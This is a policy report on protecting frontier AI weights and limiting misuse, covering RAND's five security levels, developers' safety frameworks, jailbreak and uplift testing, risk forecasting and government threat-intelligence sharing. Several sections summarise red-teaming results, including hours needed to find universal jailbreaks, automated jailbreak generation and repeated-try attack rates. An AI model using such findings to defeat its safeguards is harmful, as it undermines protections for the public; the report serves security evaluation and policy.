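The experts mostly agreed about OC1 to OC3 but disagreed much more about states. Some thought the defenses RAND proposed against criminals would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The government experts said most of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. An estimate based on known cases would therefore understate what states can do, and estimates are least reliable for the attackers who matter most to a leading laboratory.

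### Five levels of protection

Each security level includes the measures of the levels below it. The table lists a few of the measures that RAND added at each.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Access controls, multifactor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic professionals (OC2) | Weights kept only on servers, security reviews by outsiders |
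| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Software that lets staff use weights without copying them, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard state operations (OC4) | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations of the strongest states (OC5) | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, eight independent layers |

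The definitions of the higher security levels are more tentative. An SL3 system "can likely" stop its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of its own. Nevo and colleagues describe the lists of measures as rough benchmarks, not a standard for certifying laboratories.

The limit on outgoing data delays a thief, as the barriers at a nuclear plant do. Suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes. If the hardware lets out one megabyte a second, a thief needs 23 days to copy them, and the security team has that long to notice. At ten kilobytes a second, the thief needs more than six years, but that rate also allows fewer than 2,000 words a second, far too few to serve millions of customers. The experts argued heatedly about such limits, which some called incredibly useful and others thought would do little except harm legitimate use.

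A laboratory that only uses a model internally can accept a much tighter limit than one that sells access. Even so, RAND concluded in 2024 that no laboratory could yet reach SL5, because some necessary products did not exist, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

### Building for SL5 in advance

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project founded in March 2025, is trying to make the top level possible. Security staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies contributed to its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft adopts the OC5 attacker unchanged. It is mainly for a laboratory close to fully automating AI research, when its models would be most valuable to a rival state.

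Version 0.1, from March 2026, deals first with measures that take years, such as constructing shielded buildings, vetting staff and getting security features into chips. A laboratory can't add a feature to a chip that a manufacturer has already designed, and one that began building only after a warning might stay exposed for years. The task force wants American laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

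A laboratory can partly avoid estimating the likelihood of attack by paying for slow measures, such as buildings, now and putting off the most burdensome restrictions on daily work until the danger looks greater. It must still decide whether the danger is large enough to justify the buildings and, later, when to impose the restrictions.

The restrictions would be severe. The weights would stay in enclaves, each within a single facility, on a network with no outside connection. Large transfers between enclaves would have to travel on encrypted physical storage. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this could make it impossible to train one model across several distant data centers. They also leave open whether a private company can vet employees well enough to keep out a major power's spies. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes an SL5 design for the narrower job of running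 finished models, and that design also requires limited connectivity and fixed software.

According to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice does not reach SL5, and on the present path laboratories will probably automate AI research before they reach it.

### Secrets that fit in a conversation

A thief who can't copy the weights may be able to steal the methods for making them, such as better ways of training a model or preparing its data. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) extended the RAND framework to these methods. From 2012 to 2023, improvements in these methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

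Their report keeps the five classes of attacker and lists 44 attack routes, most of them carried over from the work on weights. The new ones arise because people can pass on an idea by talking, and they include drawing it out of a researcher in conversation, watching a screen from outside, and learning it from a former employee. Limiting outgoing data does little to protect an important idea, which may fit in a few lines of code. The report relies instead on compartmentalization, restricting each idea to the people who need it. At the top two levels, that could involve limits on travel, remote work and ordinary conversation between researchers.

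The experts in this study thought that attacks through people rather than computers were highly feasible for every class of attacker, even amateurs. That weakens one assumption behind ranking attackers on a single scale, since an employee who talks too freely at a conference can give a secret to someone with no budget.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say their framework is conditional. It describes what a company would need to protect a given idea from a given class of attacker, and leaves the choice of idea and attacker to the company. They say a company might reasonably choose SL4 for its weights and only the second level for its ideas if it thinks spies are more likely to go after the weights.

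### How developers choose a level

Anthropic's policy has changed several times. Its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Security Standard was meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. In 2025 the standard covered attacks by criminal hackers, terrorist groups, corporate spies, employees, and state hackers who used broad, untargeted methods. It did not cover attacks by states that specifically targeted Anthropic, or by a small number of other groups with similar resources.

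On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers its security standard covers. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The change excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. When the standard first took effect eight days later, it therefore did not fully defend against OC3, which includes insiders as senior as a member of the research team.

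The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two reasons for the company's choice of which attackers to include, and both are judgments of likelihood. The company was worried about large numbers of people getting a model without safeguards, and it thought a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards on almost any question, was more likely to cause this than theft. It added that few employees would be capable of stealing the weights.

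The first argument is reasonable for a spy, who would have little reason to share the weights. It is weaker for an angry employee, who might post them online. Anyone with enough computing power could then run the model without safeguards, and Anthropic could never fix the leak the way it could fix a jailbreak.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, contains these security measures.

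| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep the ASL-3 protections or improve them | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more uses | Roughly SL4 |
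| Fully automate or dramatically accelerate AI research | Ambitious security research projects, and central logs of all critical AI development | Roughly SL4 |

Anthropic says it can't commit on its own to the industry column, because a careful company that stopped to build defenses could fall behind careless ones. Its plan for the third row includes research into stopping the best-resourced attackers, and Anthropic (2026) reported in April that it had launched those projects. But this research does not commit Anthropic to reaching SL4 by the time a model crosses the threshold.

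The industry column of the third row also has a problem. Anthropic wants developers to show that even thieves backed by leading states would not become much more dangerous, and suggests that SL4 would be roughly enough. In RAND's scheme, SL4 stops most of a state's standard operations, and only SL5 is meant to stop its top-priority ones. The SL5 Task Force chose SL5 for models at about the same stage. Anthropic and the Task Force differ on whether a state would make stealing such a model one of its few top priorities, which is again a question about likelihood. Anthropic adds that rivals covered by a credible safety regime need not count as threats to one another's weights, so the specification depends on who the possible thieves are as well as what they can do.

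In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. An Anthropic employee replied to this kind of complaint in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the research organization GovAI judged it better, on balance, to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow. That is a fair defense of the honesty, but the change still leaves outsiders without a security level they can hold Anthropic to at the higher thresholds.

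Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks, according to GovAI. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 used RAND's levels directly. It recommended security at about SL2 for models that could help with weapons of mass destruction, SL3 for models that substantially accelerated AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 listed types of security controls, such as access management and independent audits, without tying them to a RAND level.

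The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign its safety chapter to write down a "security goal" naming the attackers their defenses are meant to withstand. The goal must include insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state, plus any others the company expects given what its models can do. This sets a minimum of roughly OC3 and leaves each company to decide whether to prepare for attacks by states.

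### How this differs from a design basis threat

| | Nuclear DBT in the United States | Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the level | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | The company's board, on a proposal from its managers |
| Whether it binds | Yes, by federal rule | Voluntary, and the company can revise it |
| Who tests the defense | Federal inspectors, using mock attackers | The company and testers it hires |
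| What happens on failure | The NRC records a finding and the plant must correct the problem | The company reports missed goals and changes in its practices |

Outsiders have some role in Anthropic's arrangement. The company must publish a risk report every three to six months. If the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information, the company must send an almost unredacted version to an independent reviewer. A separate reviewer checks about once a year whether the company followed its procedures. But reading a report is a weaker test than trying to steal the weights, and the yearly check does not cover whether the security works.

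Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American compliance regimes, including those for nuclear, chemical and health care security, for lessons that could apply to AI. They found that a regime needs an institution with authority and expertise, clear requirements, checks, and penalties. Where any of these was weak, companies complied less and left more gaps in their security. Of these, Anthropic's policy has requirements and some checks, but no outside authority and no penalty.

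The RAND study proposes three possible regimes for AI, along with a fourth option of voluntary cooperation with the government:

- Congress could create a regulator with the power to inspect high-risk developers, try to break into their systems and suspend their operations. The study rates this highest for security and compliance, and also as the greatest burden on companies.
- The government could buy AI only from developers that meet security standards. This would cover only companies that want federal business.
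- An industry body could certify developers. This would be easier on companies, but the body might set weak standards to attract members.

These ratings are the researchers' judgments, not measurements. Only the first regime, which most resembles the NRC's, has protection against states as a goal.

A law of that kind would divide responsibility very differently from the American nuclear rules. The NRC does not require power plants to fight off a foreign state's forces, whereas a private company at SL4 or SL5 has to withstand a foreign state's spies. The difference makes sense because an army can respond to an armed attack on a reactor, but nobody can recover weights that a spy has already copied. The defense of weights therefore has to work beforehand and at the laboratory. The government can still help before an attack. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has recommended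 that defense, intelligence and AI standards agencies agree on guidelines for protecting weights and try them out in a government facility.

### What is known about security at the laboratories

Since laboratories keep most of their own test results private, the public evidence comes from leaks, break-ins by researchers and news reports.

RAND wrote in 2024 that at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had already leaked irreversibly. It cited a Meta language model that appeared online in 2023 and a model whose leak the French company Mistral confirmed in January 2024. Meta had been giving its model's weights to approved researchers, so that leak is better evidence about the danger of sharing copies than about the company's security.

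International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) reports that in September 2026, researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used Claude to break into OpenAI as part of security testing and reached its private code. The break-in shows that a private security firm, without the resources of a state, could get past some of a leading laboratory's defenses. However, the researchers reached code rather than weights, and many more employees normally need access to code.

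ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), an Israeli news article dated December 6, reports that security assessments have found OpenAI and Anthropic not well enough protected against sophisticated state-sponsored attacks. If the assessments are right, both companies are probably below SL4. The article adds that stronger security could cost them a great deal.

The small number of known thefts doesn't show that the weights are safe. Copying a file leaves the original in place, and RAND notes that most campaigns by the most advanced hackers go undiscovered for years. A laboratory could therefore keep reporting that its defenses had held after its weights were stolen, whereas a nuclear plant's operator would know at once if raiders destroyed its pumps.

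## Can attackers be specified for misuse of AI models?

AI developers already specify the people who might misuse their models, though in less detail than RAND describes thieves. Most people who might misuse a model would need only an account, so developers rely on training the model to refuse harmful requests and on separate programs, called classifiers, that screen questions and answers.

### Misusers in company policies

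| Developer and date | Misuser | What the model would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Significantly help them make and use a known type of chemical or biological weapon |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A team with millions of dollars and recent doctoral graduates from top programs | Replace the world-leading specialist the team would need to develop a new weapon |
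| OpenAI, April 2025 | A "novice", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Give meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | An expert | Enable the expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | People or groups with low to medium resources | Help them enough to add severe expected harm |

Anthropic estimates that perhaps a few hundred people have the specialist skills a well-funded team would have to recruit. It set the team's size and budget to match what it thinks real attackers could manage. At its threshold for fully automated research, its industry recommendations cover much stronger attackers, including the developer's own employees, up to the chief executive, and teams backed by a leading state.

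The policies also use different baselines. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) measures the help a novice gets from a model against the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic's threshold for new weapons is set relative to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. An old baseline keeps a developer from arguing that each new model adds little to the one before it. But an attacker today can also use other companies' models, so this measure overstates how much safer the world would be without this particular model.

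All three companies describe abilities, but likelihood still plays a part. OpenAI says it worries about a novice because such help would make terrorist attacks more likely and more frequent. Google DeepMind goes further by referring to "expected harm", which includes a probability. None of the definitions gives the number of misusers, how long they would work or how often they would try. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists the number of potential attackers among the company's uncertainties. The company also withholds details of the attacks it prepares for, to avoid encouraging anyone to attempt them.

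These definitions may change. Anthropic revised its threshold for new weapons in May 2026, and OpenAI was rewriting its framework by August (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

OpenAI's thresholds for cyberattacks are based on what a model can do, with little about the attacker. A model reaches the top level, "Critical", if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a goal. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached this level. An amateur and a professional could ask such a model for the same attack, so the attacker's skill is a poor guide to the danger. OpenAI has instead limited who may use the most advanced abilities, starting with a small group of testers and then adding people who defend computer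 systems.

### How testers measure a safeguard

A misuser has to get past the safeguards and then do something harmful with the answers. Suppose a novice has a 10% chance of getting past them and, if they do, a 1% chance of making a weapon with the model's help, but no chance without it. Each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success. Developers study the two steps separately. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best tools available, to find out what a misuser could do with the answers. It also has people and programs attack the safeguards to find out whether a misuser would get the answers.

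The testers mainly look for universal jailbreaks, which work on almost any question. Anthropic concentrates on these because it expects a weapon maker to need help many times over a long period. It is less concerned about a model revealing a single forbidden fact, especially one that is already easy to find.

The main public measure of strength is how much work a skilled tester needs to find a universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models before and after release, reported such figures in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The Decoder, a technology news site, described a later test by the institute. Other testers report how often a model refuses, as SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, did in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* and OpenAI did for Astra.

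| Model tested | Misuse | Tester | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two leading models released six months apart in 2024–2025 | Biological | UK AISI | 10 minutes of expert work for the earlier model, over 7 hours for the later one |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | Cyber | UK AISI | 6 hours to develop a universal jailbreak |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | Biological | SecureBio | Refused 66% of high-risk requests, against over 90% for the best models |
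| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Cyber | OpenAI | Refused 91.5% of jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol |

The rise from ten minutes to seven hours of expert work is progress, but seven hours is still only one long working day. UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. It expected a novice to need far longer than its experts, which is probably right for someone working alone. But company policies specify the misuser's scientific training, not their skill at defeating safeguards, and a novice may be able to copy or buy a jailbreak that someone else found. Anthropic therefore pays people who report jailbreaks, watches forums and black markets for them, and aims to block new ones within days or weeks. The relevant measure is then how long a jailbreak stays usable after someone finds it, not how many hours an expert needs to find it.

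Testers may have advantages that criminals lack. When UK AISI tested OpenAI's biological safeguards, OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes, models without some of their guardrails, and access to the monitoring programs' reasoning. An outsider would probably take longer. But in February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated way of producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so hours of human work may become a poor measure of how hard an attack is. Developers also automate their testing. OpenAI spent over 700,000 hours of computing, measured on a standard AI chip, searching for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, equivalent to about 80 chips running for a year.

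Results for one kind of misuse are weak evidence about another. The institute found that safeguards against biological misuse had improved much more than others, and that basic, widely available techniques still worked against some recent models. Biological misuse is easier to guard against because few customers have an innocent reason to ask the most dangerous questions, whereas a request to find a flaw in a program could come from a criminal or from the programmer who wrote it. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after the institute's test, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

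### What a laboratory trial found

Uplift trials study the other step, what people can do once they have the answers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a physical laboratory. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet without AI, and the other 77 people could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off.

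The participants worked for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They had to carry out laboratory tasks that resemble steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus common in gene therapy. Nobody taught them the methods. The people who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The trial's core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Five of the 76 people without AI (6.6%) and four of the 77 with AI (5.2%) completed all three, a difference far too small to be meaningful. In the cell task, 69% of the AI group and 55% of the others succeeded, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also got further in 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

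After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times, which would mean that AI reduced success, to 2.6 times. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result is good evidence against a huge benefit from the models of that summer but weak evidence against a moderate one.

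Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials in the assembly task. They were much more useful for written work. UK AISI found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory plan for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%, but gave no advantage on long written virology problems. A developer that tested only written answers would therefore probably overstate how much its model helps in a laboratory.

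The trial participants also did not match the misuser described in the policies. Most were undergraduates, and Hong and colleagues excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques, whereas Anthropic's example of a misuser already has a science degree. A determined attacker might also work for longer than eight weeks and choose partners with useful skills. But the trial was easier than a real attempt in other ways, because participants received a working laboratory and all the materials, and did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project.

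The null result therefore does not show that today's models are safe. Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst case for the newest models. Many of the failures in the DNA task came from wrong sequences, an error that better models and specialized biology software can remove. Novices may also use AI better now than they did in the trial, where 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to ask what had gone wrong. UK AISI has reported from its own unpublished trials that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI and that those who used it more did better, though Hong and colleagues found no such link. Only a new trial could settle how much current models help, but its models would be old by the time the results appeared, since Hong and colleagues' results came out six months after their last session.

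### Forecasts and risk models

The rival approach is to estimate how often AI will help someone cause harm. For biological attacks, analysts have mostly asked experts. For a 2025 report, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3% a year. The median rose to 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. It fell back to 0.4% if companies also kept such models behind strong safeguards and governments made sellers of synthetic DNA screen their orders.

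By the experts' estimates, the two measures together remove 1.1 percentage points of risk a year, which would save at least 1,100 lives a year on average (0.011 × 100,000). A government could compare that with the cost of the measures, or with what it would gain by spending the money on hospitals, but it couldn't make either comparison from a description of the misuser alone.

The estimates are much less reliable than the arithmetic. In an earlier tournament that the institute ran, the median expert on biological risks gave a 3% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.8%. Months of debate did little to narrow the gap. A budget that is reasonable under the experts' estimate could look wasteful under the superforecasters'.

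Two of the forecasts can be checked against results, and both were wrong. Most experts in the 2025 survey expected that no model would match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, appeared to have done so already. For the laboratory trial, experts and superforecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, or about 9 and 21 people. The actual numbers were 5 and 4. So models did well on tests sooner than forecasters expected, but helped novices in the laboratory less than they expected. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but they are a reason to treat the 0.3% and 1.5% forecasts as rough, especially as nobody can check them against a record of such epidemics.

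For cyberattacks, analysts can build the estimate from smaller parts. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, published nine such risk models in late 2025. Each breaks one kind of attack into steps. Experts estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success and the damage. They answer separately, then see the group's answers and revise their own. SaferAI also asked AI models to act as experts. It linked the estimates to AI models' scores on standard hacking tests, so that analysts can update the risk when a better AI model appears. A computer simulation combines the estimates into a range of possible losses.

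Suppose 100 criminal groups each make ten attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victims $1 million. The yearly loss is $50 million. If AI raises the number of groups to 150, the attempts each makes to 20 a year, and the success rate to 6%, the loss rises to $180 million. Most of the increase comes from more groups making more attempts, and a test of whether the model can break into a hard target would not measure that part.

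The method also multiplies the experts' disagreements. If the highest estimate is twice the lowest for each of the three quantities that changed, the highest total is eight times the lowest. SaferAI's simulation shows this uncertainty, but it still relies on expert judgment to convert a test score into a success rate. That conversion is hard to check because victims often don't know whether their attackers used AI.

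### Many attackers and cheap tries

A nuclear plant's guards prepare for one raid at a time, by raiders who will probably die or go to prison if they fail. A public AI model may face thousands of misusers at once, and each can try again for a few cents. If 1,000 people each have an independent 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% (1 − 0.999^1,000).

| Chance for each person | 10 people try | 1,000 people try | 100,000 people try |
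|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 63% | Over 99.9% |

If each person who tries has an independent 0.1% chance of succeeding, cutting their number from 1,000 to 100 lowers the risk that at least one succeeds to 9.5%. Making the safeguards ten times as effective lowers it by the same amount. A specification of the attacker gives at most each person's chance of success. To know whether 0.1% is low enough, a developer also needs to know how many people will try, a kind of attack likelihood that a nuclear regulator can leave out.

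The chances are not independent, because people share what they find. Suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody publishes a working jailbreak, which gives each of the 1,000 people a 1% chance of success, and that without it none of them can succeed. Each person's overall chance is still 0.1%, but the chance of at least one disaster falls from 63% to 10%. If the jailbreak appears, the defender should expect about ten disasters. Fixing a known jailbreak quickly is therefore more valuable than it would seem from the average success rate.

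Repeated tries matter even for one person. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports some results by the number of attempts the attacker gets, and counts the model as successful only if it avoids unsafe help every time. This is closer to real misuse than an average refusal rate. If a model refuses 91.5% of requests and each try is independent, someone who makes 20 tries gets through at least once 83% of the time. Real attackers would do worse if the classifiers caught them or the company closed their accounts. OpenAI also makes Astra refuse more requests from accounts it considers risky, which means judging how likely each customer is to misuse the model.

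### Crimes common enough to count

Thousands of people attempt fraud, so it is frequent enough to count. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 859,532 complaints in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion. A measure that cost $10 million a year would pay for itself if it prevented 0.06% of those losses. If criminals responded by changing methods, the change would probably appear in the next year's figures. There are no comparable figures for raids on reactors or engineered epidemics.

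The counts miss the many frauds that victims never report, and a complaint seldom shows whether the criminal used AI. To estimate what AI adds, analysts need to combine the counts with tests of how much models help. UK AISI has developed tests that measure the help models give in three complex kinds of fraud and cybercrime. Describing the fraudster adds little, since persuading people to send money takes no scientific training or rare equipment.

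### Weights that nobody can recall

Safeguard testing assumes that the developer still controls the model. When a company publishes a model's weights, users can cheaply undo its refusal training, switch off the classifiers and keep using a version with known weaknesses. The 10% chance of getting past the safeguards in the earlier example rises to nearly 100%, which makes the risk from each misuser about ten times as large. Only the uplift is left to specify and test, so if OpenAI plans to release a model's weights, its framework calls for tests in which people retrain the model.

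One possible defense is to remove dangerous material from the training data. In October 2026 UK AISI reported that this worked well for published protein models, but that the protection might not last if someone retrained them.

A developer that underestimates the uplift can't correct the mistake after publishing the model, and the uplift may grow as people build better tools around it. Deciding whether to publish therefore requires forecasting misuse over many years, whereas a single test may be enough to decide whether to open an account-based service, which the company can change later.

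Published models also limit how long safeguards on closed models can help. In July 2026 the institute found that the best published models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A safeguard on the leading closed model can therefore delay wide access to its hacking abilities by about that long, which gives defenders time to fix flaws. The protection lasts only if the developers of open models also withhold those abilities.

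### What each method can answer

| Kind of misuse | Specifying the misuser | Estimating how often it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and common cybercrime | Gives little, since almost anyone could attempt it | Gives usable numbers, because police and companies can count cases and losses |
| Known biological weapons, made by people with basic training | Gives a standard that testers can check with jailbreak tests and laboratory trials | Gives rough comparisons between policies, with wide disagreement |
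| New weapons, made by a well-funded team | Shows whom to keep out, but a realistic trial would be costly and dangerous | Gives very little, because there is no record to learn from |
| Automated attacks on well-protected computer systems | Shows which customers should get the full model | Gives usable numbers for common attacks, but not for rare disasters |
| Any misuse of published weights | Gives the uplift without safeguards | Is necessary for the decision to publish, but hard to do well |

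A developer can use the specification to judge fairly clearly whether its safeguards against known biological weapons are ready, if it tests with people as capable as the specified misuser and repeats the tests for each major model. How strict the standard should be still depends on whether ten people or a thousand would try, and neither the jailbreak tests nor the laboratory trials measure that.

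## How can governments share what they know about attackers with private operators?

An AI developer can hire testers to attack its safeguards, but not to find out what a foreign intelligence service can do. The developer's government may know from spying on that service, but it usually keeps this information secret because publishing it could expose an informant or a tapped line. A company that writes an adversary specification from public reports alone will therefore tend to underestimate the attacker.

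Nuclear plants have less need for raw intelligence because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) analyzes it and gives them a finished description of the threat. AI laboratories have no regulator that does this.

Mitch and colleagues divide the information a laboratory might want into three levels. Strategic information covers long-term trends, such as whether states are trying to steal AI models. Operational information covers particular campaigns and methods. Tactical information covers details that a security team can use immediately, such as the internet address of a server that hackers control.

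A specification depends mostly on strategic information, which also loses the least value when its release is delayed. Suppose a hacking group replaces its servers every ten days. If an agency takes seven days to clear a server's address for release, defenders can use it for only three days, and if clearance takes eleven days, the address is out of date before they get it. If the agency instead learns that the group can get into networks with no outside connection, an eleven-day delay hardly matters, because the group will still have that skill next month. However, an industry expert told Mitch and colleagues that the government concentrates on tactical data, which companies can often get for themselves, and offers too little that would help executives decide how much to spend.

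### Clearing the operator's staff

Governments can share what they know most directly by giving some of an operator's employees security clearances. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can do this for employees of the companies it licenses when their work requires classified material. An on-call group of NRC staff, the Information Assessment Team, also assesses threats to plants, which anyone can report through the agency's 24-hour operations center. According to the NRC, the team sends a threat advisory to selected licensees when it learns something that plants should know, and the agency's analysts exchange information with the FBI, the CIA and other agencies.

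The Defense Department's program for its contractors depends more on what the companies report. A contractor that finds an intrusion affecting the department's sensitive information must report it within 72 hours. The department's Cyber Crime Center examines the malicious software for free, removes anything that would identify the victim, and shares the technical signs of the attack with the other members. Members with clearances can also receive classified reports. The program is voluntary, and until 2024 it was open only to cleared contractors. The department then opened it to others that handle its sensitive unclassified information, because hackers can steal weapon designs from small suppliers too.

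Security clearances allow the fullest discussion, but people who hold them often can't repeat what they learn to those who need to act on it. A cleared security chief may learn that a foreign intelligence service has a way into a certain brand of network switch, and then have to tell uncleared engineers to replace those switches without explaining why. The company also needs access to a secure room for handling secrets. Google already works with classified data, but newer laboratories may not have the facilities.

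### Removing the secret

Intelligence agencies can instead write a "tearline", a version of a classified report that leaves out the sources and methods. Mitch and colleagues trace how this could work for AI laboratories, using emails designed to steal employees' passwords:

1. Intelligence analysts write a tearline about the emails and send it to a single lead agency.
2. The agency passes it to the laboratories' security teams, which search their systems for the signs it describes.
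3. Each laboratory reports what it found, even if it found nothing.
4. The agency combines the answers, removes the companies' names and returns the result to the analysts.
5. The analysts send further details to the laboratories that the emails reached.

Reports of finding nothing help show whether attackers are targeting one company or the whole industry. But a tearline may leave out the evidence that would persuade a reader to spend money in response. An executive who reads that a state "may be interested" in model weights can't tell whether the claim comes from a recruited spy or a guess.

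### Using the secret for the operator

The government can also apply what it knows on the operator's behalf. In the electricity industry, the Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program places a sensor where a utility's network meets the internet. The sensor sends encrypted data about the traffic to the Department of Energy's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. Analysts there compare the data with government intelligence, some of it classified. If something matches, they send the utility an unclassified warning without showing it the intelligence that triggered the warning.

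In 2013, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) opened its Enhanced Cybersecurity Services program to critical infrastructure. DHS gave a few cleared telecommunications companies classified signatures, the patterns that identify known attacks. The companies kept the signatures in secure facilities and used them to filter customers' email and block connections to hostile servers. Customers needed no clearance and learned little more than that the company had blocked something.

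Both services protect against attacks the government has already identified, so they do little against a method it has never seen. The customer also learns almost nothing about its attackers. A utility that received 40 warnings last year knows that somebody is interested in it, but not how strong a defense it needs.

Mock attacks by government teams can teach an operator more. The Defense Department's Cyber Assessment Program uses classified reporting to make its mock hackers behave like those of real states. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) once spent eight months simulating a sophisticated state's attack on a civilian federal agency, whereas commercial tests typically last two or three months. A laboratory that went through such a test would see which of its defenses failed, without reading the intelligence behind the attack.

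This looks like the most useful channel for laboratories guarding weights, because it also provides the independent check they now lack. But the Defense Department's teams are short of staff, and CISA's teams lost people to government cuts in early 2025. Laboratories may also hesitate to let officials into their networks because of trade secrets, customers' privacy and the chance that a bad result would lead to regulation. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with open exercises in which the attackers and defenders work together.

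| Channel | What the operator learns | Use for writing a specification |
|---|---|---|
| Clearances | Classified assessments, shared with a few employees | High, if the assessments cover intentions and skills |
| Tearlines and advisories | Conclusions without the evidence | Moderate |
| Monitoring and blocking services | That an attack matched something on a secret list | Low |
| Government mock attacks | Which defenses fail against state methods | High, but only for the methods tested |

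### How well sharing has worked

Participation has been uneven. The utilities in the electricity program serve about three-quarters of American customers, but the blocking service grew much more slowly. The DHS inspector general reported in 2014 that about 40 organizations had joined it, from three of the 16 sectors the government counts as critical infrastructure.

The main unclassified channel, Automated Indicator Sharing, sends signs of attacks from computer to computer so that members can block them without waiting for a person to read a report. The DHS inspector general found in 2020 that the department had made limited progress in improving it, and found in 2022 that most of the indicators lacked the context members needed to act on them. A 2024 review found that the number of indicators shared fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, partly because one important federal agency had stopped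 contributing over security concerns. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in 2023 that secrecy and slow delivery, both long-standing problems, still hindered sharing with critical infrastructure.

Mitch and colleagues also cite a 2019 survey of American and British organizations that used threat intelligence. Only 17% of respondents named industry sharing centers as their main source, and 15% to 18% named a government program. These figures are weaker evidence of failure than they seem, because a source can be valuable without being the main one. A company might get nearly all of its warnings from a commercial supplier but its most important one from the government.

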